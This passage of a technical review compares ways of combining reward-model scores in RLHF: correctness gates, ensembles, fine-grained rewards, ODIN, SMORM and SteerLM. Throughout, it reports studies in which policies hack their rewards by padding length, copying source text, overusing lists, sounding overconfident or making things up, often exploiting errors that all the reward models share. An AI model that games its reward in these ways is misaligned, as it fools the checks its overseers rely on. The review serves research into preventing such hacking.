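| Priority order, two specialists | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

Equal weights cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell sharply. The priority order gave the best accuracy and reasoning, but the specialist it used for both had already scored 0.744 on accuracy and 0.770 on reasoning, with 0.796 on conciseness. The student therefore differed little from this specialist, its main teacher, and the priority order added very little conciseness.

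A version with four specialists and five attributes is a better test of the order itself. Accuracy rose to 0.748, but fell below the starting model's when specialists were assigned to answers at random. Following the order without removing conflicting advice kept 54% of the best specialist's gain in accuracy, and removing the conflicts raised this to 91%, although each figure has a standard error of 13 to 15 points. Lower priorities fared worse, with scores for checking one's work and for efficient reasoning ending slightly below where they started. This is the characteristic weakness of a strict order, since a specialist far down the list is assigned an answer only when everything above it is satisfactory. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the method requires a separately trained model for each specialism.

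### Rewarding conciseness only when the answer is correct

The row labelled "correctness gate" uses a much simpler idea. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $Q$ is reasoning quality and $S$ is conciseness, the reward is

$$R = \frac{C\,(w_c + w_q Q + w_s S)}{w_c + w_q + w_s}$$

This gate multiplies the reward and is separate from the small network that sets ArmoRM's weights. With equal weights, a correct answer that scores 0.7 for reasoning and 0.8 for conciseness receives a reward of 0.83. A wrong answer with the same two scores gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.50. Every correct answer gets at least 0.33, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, however high its reasoning and conciseness scores are.

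This addresses the failure of additive independence, because brevity now has value only in the answers where people want it. With all three weights equal, accuracy was 0.734 with the gate and 0.559 without it. The two runs also normalised their rewards differently, but the gate probably accounts for much of the 17.5-point gap. The conciseness specialist's result is consistent with this. Its reward was $C \times S$, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of $C$ and $S$, and it raised conciseness from 0.785 to 0.813 while accuracy stayed at 0.711.

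The gate gives no signal on problems too hard for the policy. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, they all earn zero, even if one contains a slip in the last line and another is nonsense. The gate also weakens the pressure to be brief, as Liu and colleagues found when they restricted their length reward to correct answers.

A gate also depends on knowing which answers are correct. A program can check the answer to a competition problem, but for most questions a developer would have to rely on a learned correctness score. NVIDIA's five-attribute model picked the right answer only about 60% of the time in mathematics and code, so a gate based on such scores would often withhold the whole reward from a good answer and give it to a bad one. With a weighted sum, the same mistake would affect only part of the reward.

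### How far a tuned sum gets

Defenders of the weighted sum can argue that it takes little computation, is easy to inspect, and loses most of its faults with careful tuning. The mathematics results partly support this. Weighting correctness 25 to 1 recovered 14 of the 15 points of accuracy lost with equal weights, and the answers were still shorter than the starting model's. But the policy was still less accurate than before training, whereas the correctness gate made it more accurate without any weight tuning.

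One likely reason is that correctness, whatever its weight, doesn't distinguish between the answers to a prompt when all of them are right or all are wrong. Conciseness still pushes the policy towards shorter answers, and this tendency can carry over to problems that need more work.

In the other experiments, the alternatives also did better than weighted sums. The saturating transform beat the best of nine weights, Safe RLHF beat sums with seven different weights, and the method with proxy points beat weights chosen after ten runs. But the people who ran each comparison were proposing the alternative, and most of them used small models and two or three attributes. They also chose conflicting attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness or accuracy and brevity.

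When attributes rise and fall together, the choice of rule matters much less. Few answers in HelpSteer2 score high on correctness and low on helpfulness, or the reverse, so taking the minimum of the two scores would rank most pairs of answers in the same order as averaging them. Developers can also use different rules at different levels. Magomere and colleagues took geometric means across the claims in a sentence, because one bad claim undermines the whole sentence, and then added the resulting rewards for accuracy, quality and format with equal weights.

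## Ensembles of reward models and resistance to reward hacking

Any combined score contains the mistakes in the original scores, and a policy in training tends to exploit those mistakes. A common defence is an ensemble, which is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. The word can refer to a group with a separate model for each quality, such as correctness or clarity, or to a group of models that all learned to predict the same score but started from different random initial weights.

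If attribute models disagree about an answer, the answer may simply be better in one way than in another. If copies disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The usual rules for combining scores therefore mean different things in the two cases:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
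| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the three models are copies that predict overall quality. If their errors are independent, the average is a reasonable estimate, and it favours A. The minimum protects against the two high scores for A being mistakes. Subtracting the variance also penalises A, because disagreement among the copies suggests that A is unlike the answers they were trained on. More training data would probably bring the three scores closer together.

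Now suppose the models score correctness, clarity and brevity. Answer A is correct, clear and long, so its three scores can differ and all be accurate. The average is then a weighted sum with equal weights, and the minimum is high only if the answer does well on all three attributes. The variance does not measure uncertainty, and subtracting it can penalize an improvement. An answer with three scores of 0 gets a total of 0. If it becomes fully correct but stays unclear and long, its scores are 4, 0 and 0, and the total falls to −0.44. That fall would be easier to defend if the models were copies scoring the same quality, since two of the three would have given the answer a 0.

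### Copies of one reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. They flipped 25% of its preferences at random to imitate disagreement between people, then trained five small reward models on the same data. The five models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

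In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules in the table raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The gold score eventually fell with the plain average, a sign of reward hacking, but not with the minimum or the variance penalty. In PPO training, those two rules reduced hacking but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which limited the policy's performance. Five reward models did little better than four.

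Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But for summaries and helpful dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices. Reward models that differ only in fine-tuning, like those Coste and colleagues used, are therefore less independent than models pretrained separately.

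The results of best-of-n sampling on summaries fit this. A larger reward model scored the chosen summaries above those from the original policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose them, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs. The rule for combining scores mattered less than whether the models shared a pretraining run. Averaging the scores was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

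The minimum also requires some care with Bradley-Terry scores, because each copy can have its own arbitrary offset on each prompt. If one copy scores every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do, it will probably never supply the minimum, so its opinion won't count. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero:

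$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

Even the most varied ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and dropped numbers, which are easy to get wrong. In each case, all five copies rewarded the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the copies disagree mostly about borderline cases, and that training moves the policy far from those, to answers where all the copies make the same mistake.

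### How much another copy adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this. If $J$ copies each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, the error of the average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

Five copies with independent errors cut the variance to 20% of a single copy's. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 60%. The expected disagreement between copies is

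$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

if they have the same offset on each prompt. This shrinks as the correlation grows, so an ensemble can look more certain as it becomes less reliable. Nor can any calculation on the scores reveal a shared error. If every copy scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the trained policy. If the copies are unbiased, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of copies $n$ grows. If they share a bias, adding copies brings the policy closer to the biased preferences.

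In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The judges may be more independent than this suggests, because their errors were measured against another learned judge. Whenever that judge underrates an answer, all four appear to overrate it together.

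They avoided this problem in a second test that used mathematics problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems. The average of five judges picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the best single judge for 7.5%. The minimum, a variance penalty and learned weights all did about as well as the plain average. With so few correct answers to find, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between these rules.

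Using different model families doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but the policy's accuracy on school mathematics improved early on and then fell while the reward kept rising.

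Copies also take extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles, including several output heads on one shared network. Another method, WARM, introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. This gives exactly the average of their scores for linear heads on the same frozen network, but only an approximation for whole networks. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the WARM work used only models with the same pretraining, which form a less varied ensemble than models with different pretraining. The merged model also returns just one score, so developers can no longer take the minimum of several scores or measure disagreement between them.

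### Separate models for separate faults

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, built an ensemble of the other kind. Annotators read long answers to factual questions and marked three sorts of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each. The relevance model judges each part of a sentence, the factuality model judges each whole sentence, and both return +1 for a pass and −1 for a fault. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. Apart from the KL penalty, the total reward is

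$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} R_k(x,y,j)$$

where $L_k$ is the number of segments that model $k$ judges. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. PPO received each reward at the end of the segment that earned it, which shows the policy where a fault is.

Because the rewards add up over segments, the weights affect how long the answers are. A true but irrelevant sentence with no internal breaks earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2. Raising the relevance weight to 0.4 halves the gain, and lowering it to 0.2 raises the gain to 0.3. The trained policies did write shorter answers at higher relevance weights, with an average length of 110 at a weight of 0.2, 99 at 0.3 and 75 at 0.4.

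On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer faults of each kind in the new policy's answers than in those of a policy trained on overall preferences. They preferred the new policy's answers overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The new policy was trained with a separate reward for each kind of fault and with rewards given throughout the answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

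A more useful experiment for understanding hacking removed one reward model at a time:

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Overlap with reference | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 | 94 |

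Each reward model blocked an easy way to exploit another. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, which earned a very high completeness score. Without the factuality model, it gave short answers and made things up. The scores in the first three columns come from the reward models themselves, but overlap with human-written reference answers was also highest when training used all three.

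### Whether several attributes leave less room for hacking

Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that attributes make hacking harder because a policy has to improve on all of them at once, but a weighted sum doesn't require this. A policy can raise the total by inflating whichever attribute score is easiest to exploit, as long as the other scores don't fall too far.

The scores can also be wrong together, because attribute heads usually share a network and learn from the same answers. A confident, well-organised falsehood may raise predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence at the same time. Correctness and helpfulness heads trained on HelpSteer2's ratings may give nearly the same scores. Extra attributes give the most protection when they penalise a trick that the others reward, as relevance did for copied text.

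*ODIN* (2024) applies this idea to length. Its reward model has a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$ on one network, and Bradley-Terry training fits their sum to people's preferences. A second loss separates them, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is a correlation:

$$|\rho(r^Q,\ell)| - \rho(r^L,\ell)$$

The length term in ODIN's training loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality head's score has no correlation with length and the length head's score has a perfect one. The length head thus captures the part of people's preferences that length can predict, and the developers discard it before training the policy. Unlike Fine-Grained RLHF, which adds all its scores together, ODIN learns a length score in order to remove the effect of length from the quality score. Policies trained on ODIN's quality head did better at a given length than those trained on an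 ordinary reward model, even one with a tuned length penalty.

However, a policy can still exploit other biases after one is removed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy expressed more confidence as another way to raise its reward. The penalty may also have increased confidence more directly, because leaving out "I'm not certain" shortens an answer.

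They also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, because a trained policy writes different answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend training at least two policies, or using best-of-n sampling with at least two, and tracking several biases in the results. Attribute-based models have the same problem, since a model with five heads can't directly penalise overconfidence or flattery if no head measures them.

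### Training one score and the attributes together

SMORM, which Zhang and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses attributes mainly to improve a single score. One network feeds two output layers. The first, with weights $w_S$, gives an overall score and learns from preference pairs. The second, with weights $W_M$, gives the attribute scores and learns from ratings $s$. If $h$ is the network's hidden state, the training loss is

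$$-\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)]\big) + \big\|W_M^\top h(x',y') - s\big\|^2$$

averaged over the pairs and the rated answers, which don't have to be the same texts. SMORM-F uses only the overall score, SMORM-L averages the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the outputs of both layers. All of them process each answer only once.

For the main hacking test, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on Skywork80K, which has about 80,000 preference pairs, and on HelpSteer2's five attributes. They kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in Skywork80K, so SMORM's training data had extra ratings but no extra texts. The policy, another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, was trained using PPO with no KL penalty on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback, a collection that wasn't used to train the reward models. Best-of-n sampling used 1,000 held-out prompts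 from the same collection.

They compared SMORM with ODIN and with GRM, the method in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). GRM makes the reward model keep practising text generation while it learns to score, so that its hidden state remains useful on unfamiliar answers. Another comparison, the separate pair, averaged the scores of an ordinary reward model and a separately trained attribute model. The gold scores moved as follows:

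| Reward model | PPO training | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell as $n$ grew |
| Separate pair | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with the single-score model alone |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rose most | Rose most |

In the separate pair, the attribute model made the choices in best-of-n sampling worse. This counts against the idea that adding attribute scores to the reward is enough to protect it from hacking. Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the attribute model's poor accuracy, which is plausible. In another of their experiments, a Gemma attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 scored only 55.8 on RewardBench, little better than guessing, while a single-score model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 64.2.

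SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M even though its reward contains no attribute scores. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the shared network on the attribute ratings, without requiring the policy to satisfy each attribute separately. It is unclear whether all five attributes are needed, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version with only a helpfulness head.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still performed best. Hacking was more visible when the reward model and the policy both used Unified-Feedback. In that setting, PPO training against the ordinary model or GRM raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, while training against SMORM kept raising it.

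Training on preference pairs also improved the attribute heads. The researchers converted HelpSteer2's ratings into pairs, which required no new annotation, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both forms. Averaging the attribute heads' outputs then gave a RewardBench score of 56.8, up from 51.3 with the ratings alone.

### What SMORM's theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM-F works without its attribute scores. If $r_s$ is the overall score and $\bar r$ is the average of the predicted attribute scores, then once both output layers are fully trained,

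$$\bar r(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. A high overall score therefore guarantees a minimum for the attribute average. The main assumption is a positive correlation: taken together, the attribute ratings must tend to rise in the direction that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. This is reasonable for most preference data, but individual attributes can still go the other way. If the positive and negative relations cancel out, $c$ is zero and the guarantee no longer depends on the overall score.

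Even with a positive $c$, the guarantee is weak. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Raising the overall score from 2 to 4 lifts the guaranteed minimum from 0 to 1, but the attribute average could still fall from 3 to 1.5. The average can also be high despite a very low correctness score, and it counts verbosity as a benefit. Both sides of the inequality are predictions from the same network, so an answer that both output layers wrongly score highly easily satisfies it.

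The proof also treats the hidden state as fixed, so the same kind of bound would hold if someone froze an ordinary reward model and fitted attribute heads to it afterwards, as ArmoRM does. The proof therefore can't explain why training the two together improves the result. According to a second theorem, joint training helps because each task provides information about the shared parameters, which lowers the error of both scores when there is enough data and the model can represent the true scores.

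### Who judged the hacking tests

The gold scores in SMORM's tests came from another reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. Its training covered the kind of prompt that was unfamiliar to the models under test, but it was still a learned single-score model. If it and SMORM both reward a certain style, a policy that exploits this will appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their own work. Their gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking, and it detected less hacking than a separate language model did.

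Zhang and colleagues also tracked the five attributes during PPO. Training against the ordinary reward model raised only complexity and verbosity, while training against SMORM-F raised all five, so answers still became wordier. However, these scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a network with the reward that the SMORM-F policy was trained to maximise.

GPT-4o served as a more independent judge of policies whose reward models were trained on Unified-Feedback. With reward models trained on 40,000 pairs, it preferred the SMORM-F policy's answers over 500 prompts to those of the ordinary model's policy 75.7% of the time and to those of GRM's policy 69.5% of the time. With 400,000 pairs, the figures were 71.3% and 65.7%. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail as well as helpfulness and accuracy, which may have favoured longer answers.

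## Conditioning a language model on attribute values

The rules described so far combine attribute scores into a reward, and training changes the policy to increase that reward. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning instead puts the scores in the language model's input, so that a user can ask for an answer with, say, correctness 4 and verbosity 2. The user can change these values with each prompt without retraining the model.

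A weighted sum can't express a request for medium length. Suppose three answers are all correct but differ in verbosity:

| Answer | Correctness | Verbosity | Sum with weights 0.8 and −0.4 | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.4 | Squared distance from (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4 |

The short answer ranks first with any negative weight on verbosity, and the long one with any positive weight. With a weight of zero, all three tie. The medium answer ranks first only in the last column, which measures how far each answer is from the request.

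Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, write this goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\big(\hat R_i(y) - \tau_i\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat R_i$ is an attribute score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the level the user requested. (They are not the team behind SMORM.) The weights $w_i$ matter only when the model can't meet the whole request. If a user wants a complete proof in one line, for example, something has to give, and the weights determine what.

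Choosing a level is most useful for stylistic attributes such as verbosity, complexity or humour. A user would normally request the top level for correctness and coherence, because hardly anyone wants a correctness of 3 when 4 is available.

### SteerLM's four steps

NVIDIA's SteerLM, published in October 2023, trains a model to follow such requests. Dong and colleagues describe four steps.

The first step is to train the attribute prediction model on human ratings. Dong and colleagues used seven of the Open Assistant labels and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9. In the second step, this model labels more data, including 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, which has no attribute ratings. It also relabels the Open Assistant answers, which evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators.

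The third step is the attribute-conditioned fine-tuning itself. The input consists of the user's prompt followed by a string that lists the value of each attribute in turn, beginning for example with

`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`

and the model learns to produce the answer that has those values. If $v$ is the string, $x$ the prompt and $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)} \sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

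This is the usual fine-tuning loss with $v$ added to the input. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate every example, so developers try to remove poor answers. SteerLM can train on them because their labels mark them as poor. If the data includes "Canberra" with quality 9 and the four paragraphs about Sydney with quality 1, the model can learn to write answers like the second only when the input specifies low quality.

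In the fourth step, the model generates new training data. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of attribute values in the training data that had quality 9, picked combinations at random, and sampled several answers to each training prompt. The attribute prediction model then rated these answers, and a second round of fine-tuning used the ratings as labels. If the request was for humour 6 but the answer was rated 2, it became a training example of humour 2.

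SteerLM needs no reward during training, so it avoids most of the components PPO requires. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the original HelpSteer data, their RLHF baseline took five times as much computation as SteerLM.

### The results from 2023

Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts. They requested a value of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute. GPT-4 then scored SteerLM's and ChatGPT 3.5's answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. SteerLM's total was 104.2% of ChatGPT's, a strong result for 2023, though ChatGPT 3.5 is now a long-outdated baseline.

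They also built the method up one part at a time:

| Training | Share of ChatGPT 3.5's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant answers without labels | 79.7 |
| With human labels | 96.2 |
| With extra training on the 3,400 best-rated answers | 98.1 |
| With predicted labels instead of human ones | 102.7 |
| With HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7 |
| With resampling | 104.2 |

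The human labels produced the largest gain, 16.5 points, but over a weak baseline. The baseline model was trained on every Open Assistant answer, with nothing to mark which were good or bad. Guanaco was trained only on the top-rated Open Assistant answers and reached 102.4% without any attribute labels, although it was larger, with 65 billion parameters. Much of the gain from labels therefore probably comes from separating good answers from bad ones, for which a single quality label might be enough. Dong and colleagues themselves give most of the credit to the quality label.

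A later experiment fits this explanation. *HelpSteer2* applied SteerLM to two training sets and tested the resulting models on MT Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10. Conditioning raised the score from 6.75 to 7.44 when training on Open Assistant, whose answers vary widely in quality, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 when training on Daring Anteater, a mostly synthetic set with more uniformly good answers.

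Replacing human labels with predicted ones added 4.6 points, which suggests that the attribute prediction model smoothed out inconsistent ratings. Resampling added only 0.5 points, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their HelpSteer experiments.

Human judges separated the models less clearly than GPT-4 did. Twelve volunteers ranked answers from SteerLM, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco, which gave Elo ratings of 1040, 981 and 977. The 95% intervals for SteerLM (951 to 1126) and ChatGPT (897 to 1070) overlap heavily, so the human evaluation doesn't establish that SteerLM was better. SteerLM's answers were also longer, averaging 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They consider the effect slight because SteerLM's lead over its closest rival was almost as large with human judges (59 Elo points) as with GPT-4 (74), but people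 may favour long answers too.

### Why the answers can miss the request

SteerLM trains the model only to raise the probability of existing answers given their labels, without evaluating any answers that the model writes itself. In principle this could be enough, because a model that had learned the exact distribution of answers for every prompt and label would always produce answers with the requested labels, at least according to the attribute prediction model.

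In practice, the data contains only a few answers to each prompt, and often just one, so the model has to learn from other prompts how a wordier or funnier answer would read. If the labels do little to help predict the next token, the model can ignore them with little increase in training loss.

Correctness is especially hard to request because a label of 4 in the input marks the answer as right but doesn't supply it. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia won't learn it from a request for correctness 4, though it may learn to sound more certain.

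Resampling doesn't solve the problem, because the fourth step relabels a miss and trains on it instead of making it less likely.

### SteerLM 2.0

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues tried to make the answers match the request more closely. They started by defining the ideal model. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $P(a \mid x,y)$ be the probability that this answer has the requested attribute values $a$. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model should write $y$ with probability

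$$P(y \mid a,x) = \frac{P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)}, \qquad P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y'} P(a \mid x,y')\,P(y' \mid x)$$

The denominator is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the ideal probability is proportional to the product in the numerator. An answer should be likely if an ordinary model might well write it and it probably has the requested attribute values.

This target has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF with a KL penalty, if the reward is $\log P(a \mid x,y)$ and the penalty's weight is 1, so SteerLM 2.0 is closer to RLHF than it looks. The main difference is that SteerLM 2.0's reward is highest near the requested values, whereas a weighted sum keeps rising or falling as a score increases.

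The HelpSteer2 reward model predicts one number per attribute, not a probability for each level. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the prediction to a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. They chose 24 to match the distribution of the training data. A prediction of 3.2 out of 4 gives $r = 0.8$ and a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.32 points on the original scale. The spread depends only on the predicted score, so two answers with the same score get the same spread even if readers agree about one and disagree about the other.

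The next step is to train a model $Q_\theta$ to approximate the ideal one. Wang and colleagues can't sample from the ideal model directly, so they draw ten answers to each prompt from the original SteerLM model, $Q'$, and correct for the difference with importance weights:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}$$

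They rescale each set of weights to add up to 1 across the ten answers, which gives $w'_i$ and $b'_i$. The gradient of the loss is then approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\sum_i (w'_i - b'_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)$$

Here $w'_i$ is the weight an answer should have among the samples, and $b'_i$ is the weight it has now. Training raises the answer's probability if $w'_i$ is larger and lowers it if $b'_i$ is larger. The following table gives an example with three sampled answers. Training starts with $Q_\theta$ equal to $Q'$, so each $b'_i$ is 0.33.

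| Answer | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(a \mid x,y)$ | Ideal probability | $Q'(y \mid a,x)$ | $w'_i$ | $w'_i - b'_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.49 | +0.16 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.39 | +0.06 |

An ordinary model would be most likely to write the first answer, but that answer probably lacks the requested values, so training pushes its probability down. The original SteerLM has no such push. The third answer is the most likely to have the requested values, but training raises the second answer's probability more because an ordinary model is more likely to write it.

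Importance weights can be erratic for long texts. If the ordinary model gives each token of a 300-token answer 1% more probability than $Q'$ does, the answer's weight rises by a factor of about 20. One of the ten samples could then dominate the update for reasons that have little to do with its attributes.

### What SteerLM 2.0 improved

Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 on a single set of requested attribute values: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Their results therefore show how well the method produces generally good answers, but not whether it improves control over the attributes.

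The choice of 2 for style also shows that the meaning of a level depends on the dataset. With the original HelpSteer, the default request was 4 for all five attributes. The answers in HelpSteer2 were more complex and about three times as long, and Wang and colleagues found that asking for 2 for style gave better results.

They compared SteerLM with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. All the models in this table started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model:

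| Training | MT Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.96 | 39.6 | 32.87 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 | 29.17 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 33.17 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 31.10 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 39.1 | 29.93 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench but below DPO on Arena Hard and below PPO on AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of simple requests. It also scored slightly below plain fine-tuning on both Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM does well on MT Bench because each question there contains several requirements, and comparing ten similar answers helps a model learn which small differences matter.

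That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so it is the least independent of the three tests. SteerLM 2.0 improves on the original SteerLM by only 0.11 points on MT Bench. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, found a difference of the same size between two ways of training a SteerLM model and considered it noise. Full fine-tuning scored 7.54, and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters scored 7.43. The Arena Hard and AlpacaEval differences are also modest compared with their margins of error. These results therefore don't clearly show that SteerLM 2.0 is better than SteerLM.

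### A version that drifted

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports a much worse outcome for a SteerLM-style model. The paper proposes ALT, which conditions a model on verbal feedback instead of numbers. For a dialogue task, GPT-3.5 sorted each answer into one of four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". The ALT model had the category's name in its input, while the SteerLM version had a numerical string such as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

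With ALT, the number of answers in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by 50%. The SteerLM version also became less harmful, but largely by refusing to answer or changing the subject, and its share of helpful answers did not increase. The SteerLM version's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a reference model, became very large, while ALT's stayed close to the starting model's. In one example, a user asks what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the SteerLM version repeats several times that the sister is not a person living in the world.

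High perplexity doesn't always indicate bad text. The answers people preferred in the same dataset had a perplexity of about 190, so a model can also move away from its starting point by writing more like a person. The example suggests that this didn't happen here.

This procedure differed from NVIDIA's. Dong and colleagues trained an attribute prediction model on human ratings, did one large round of fine-tuning on existing answers, and added at most one round of resampling. The ALT team used GPT-3.5 for the ratings and repeated a cycle of sampling and fine-tuning 20 times, so the model learned mostly from its own answers. They also dropped the KL penalty for this task. Their model had 2.8 billion parameters, while the main model Dong and colleagues tested had 43 billion. These differences could explain why NVIDIA didn't report such drift.

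They can't explain why ALT did better, since ALT went through the same cycles, also without a KL penalty. The most likely reason is the wording. A pretrained language model already has some representation of "very helpful", but it has to learn from scratch what the 2 in "helpful:2" means. A larger model with more labelled data may learn this more easily.

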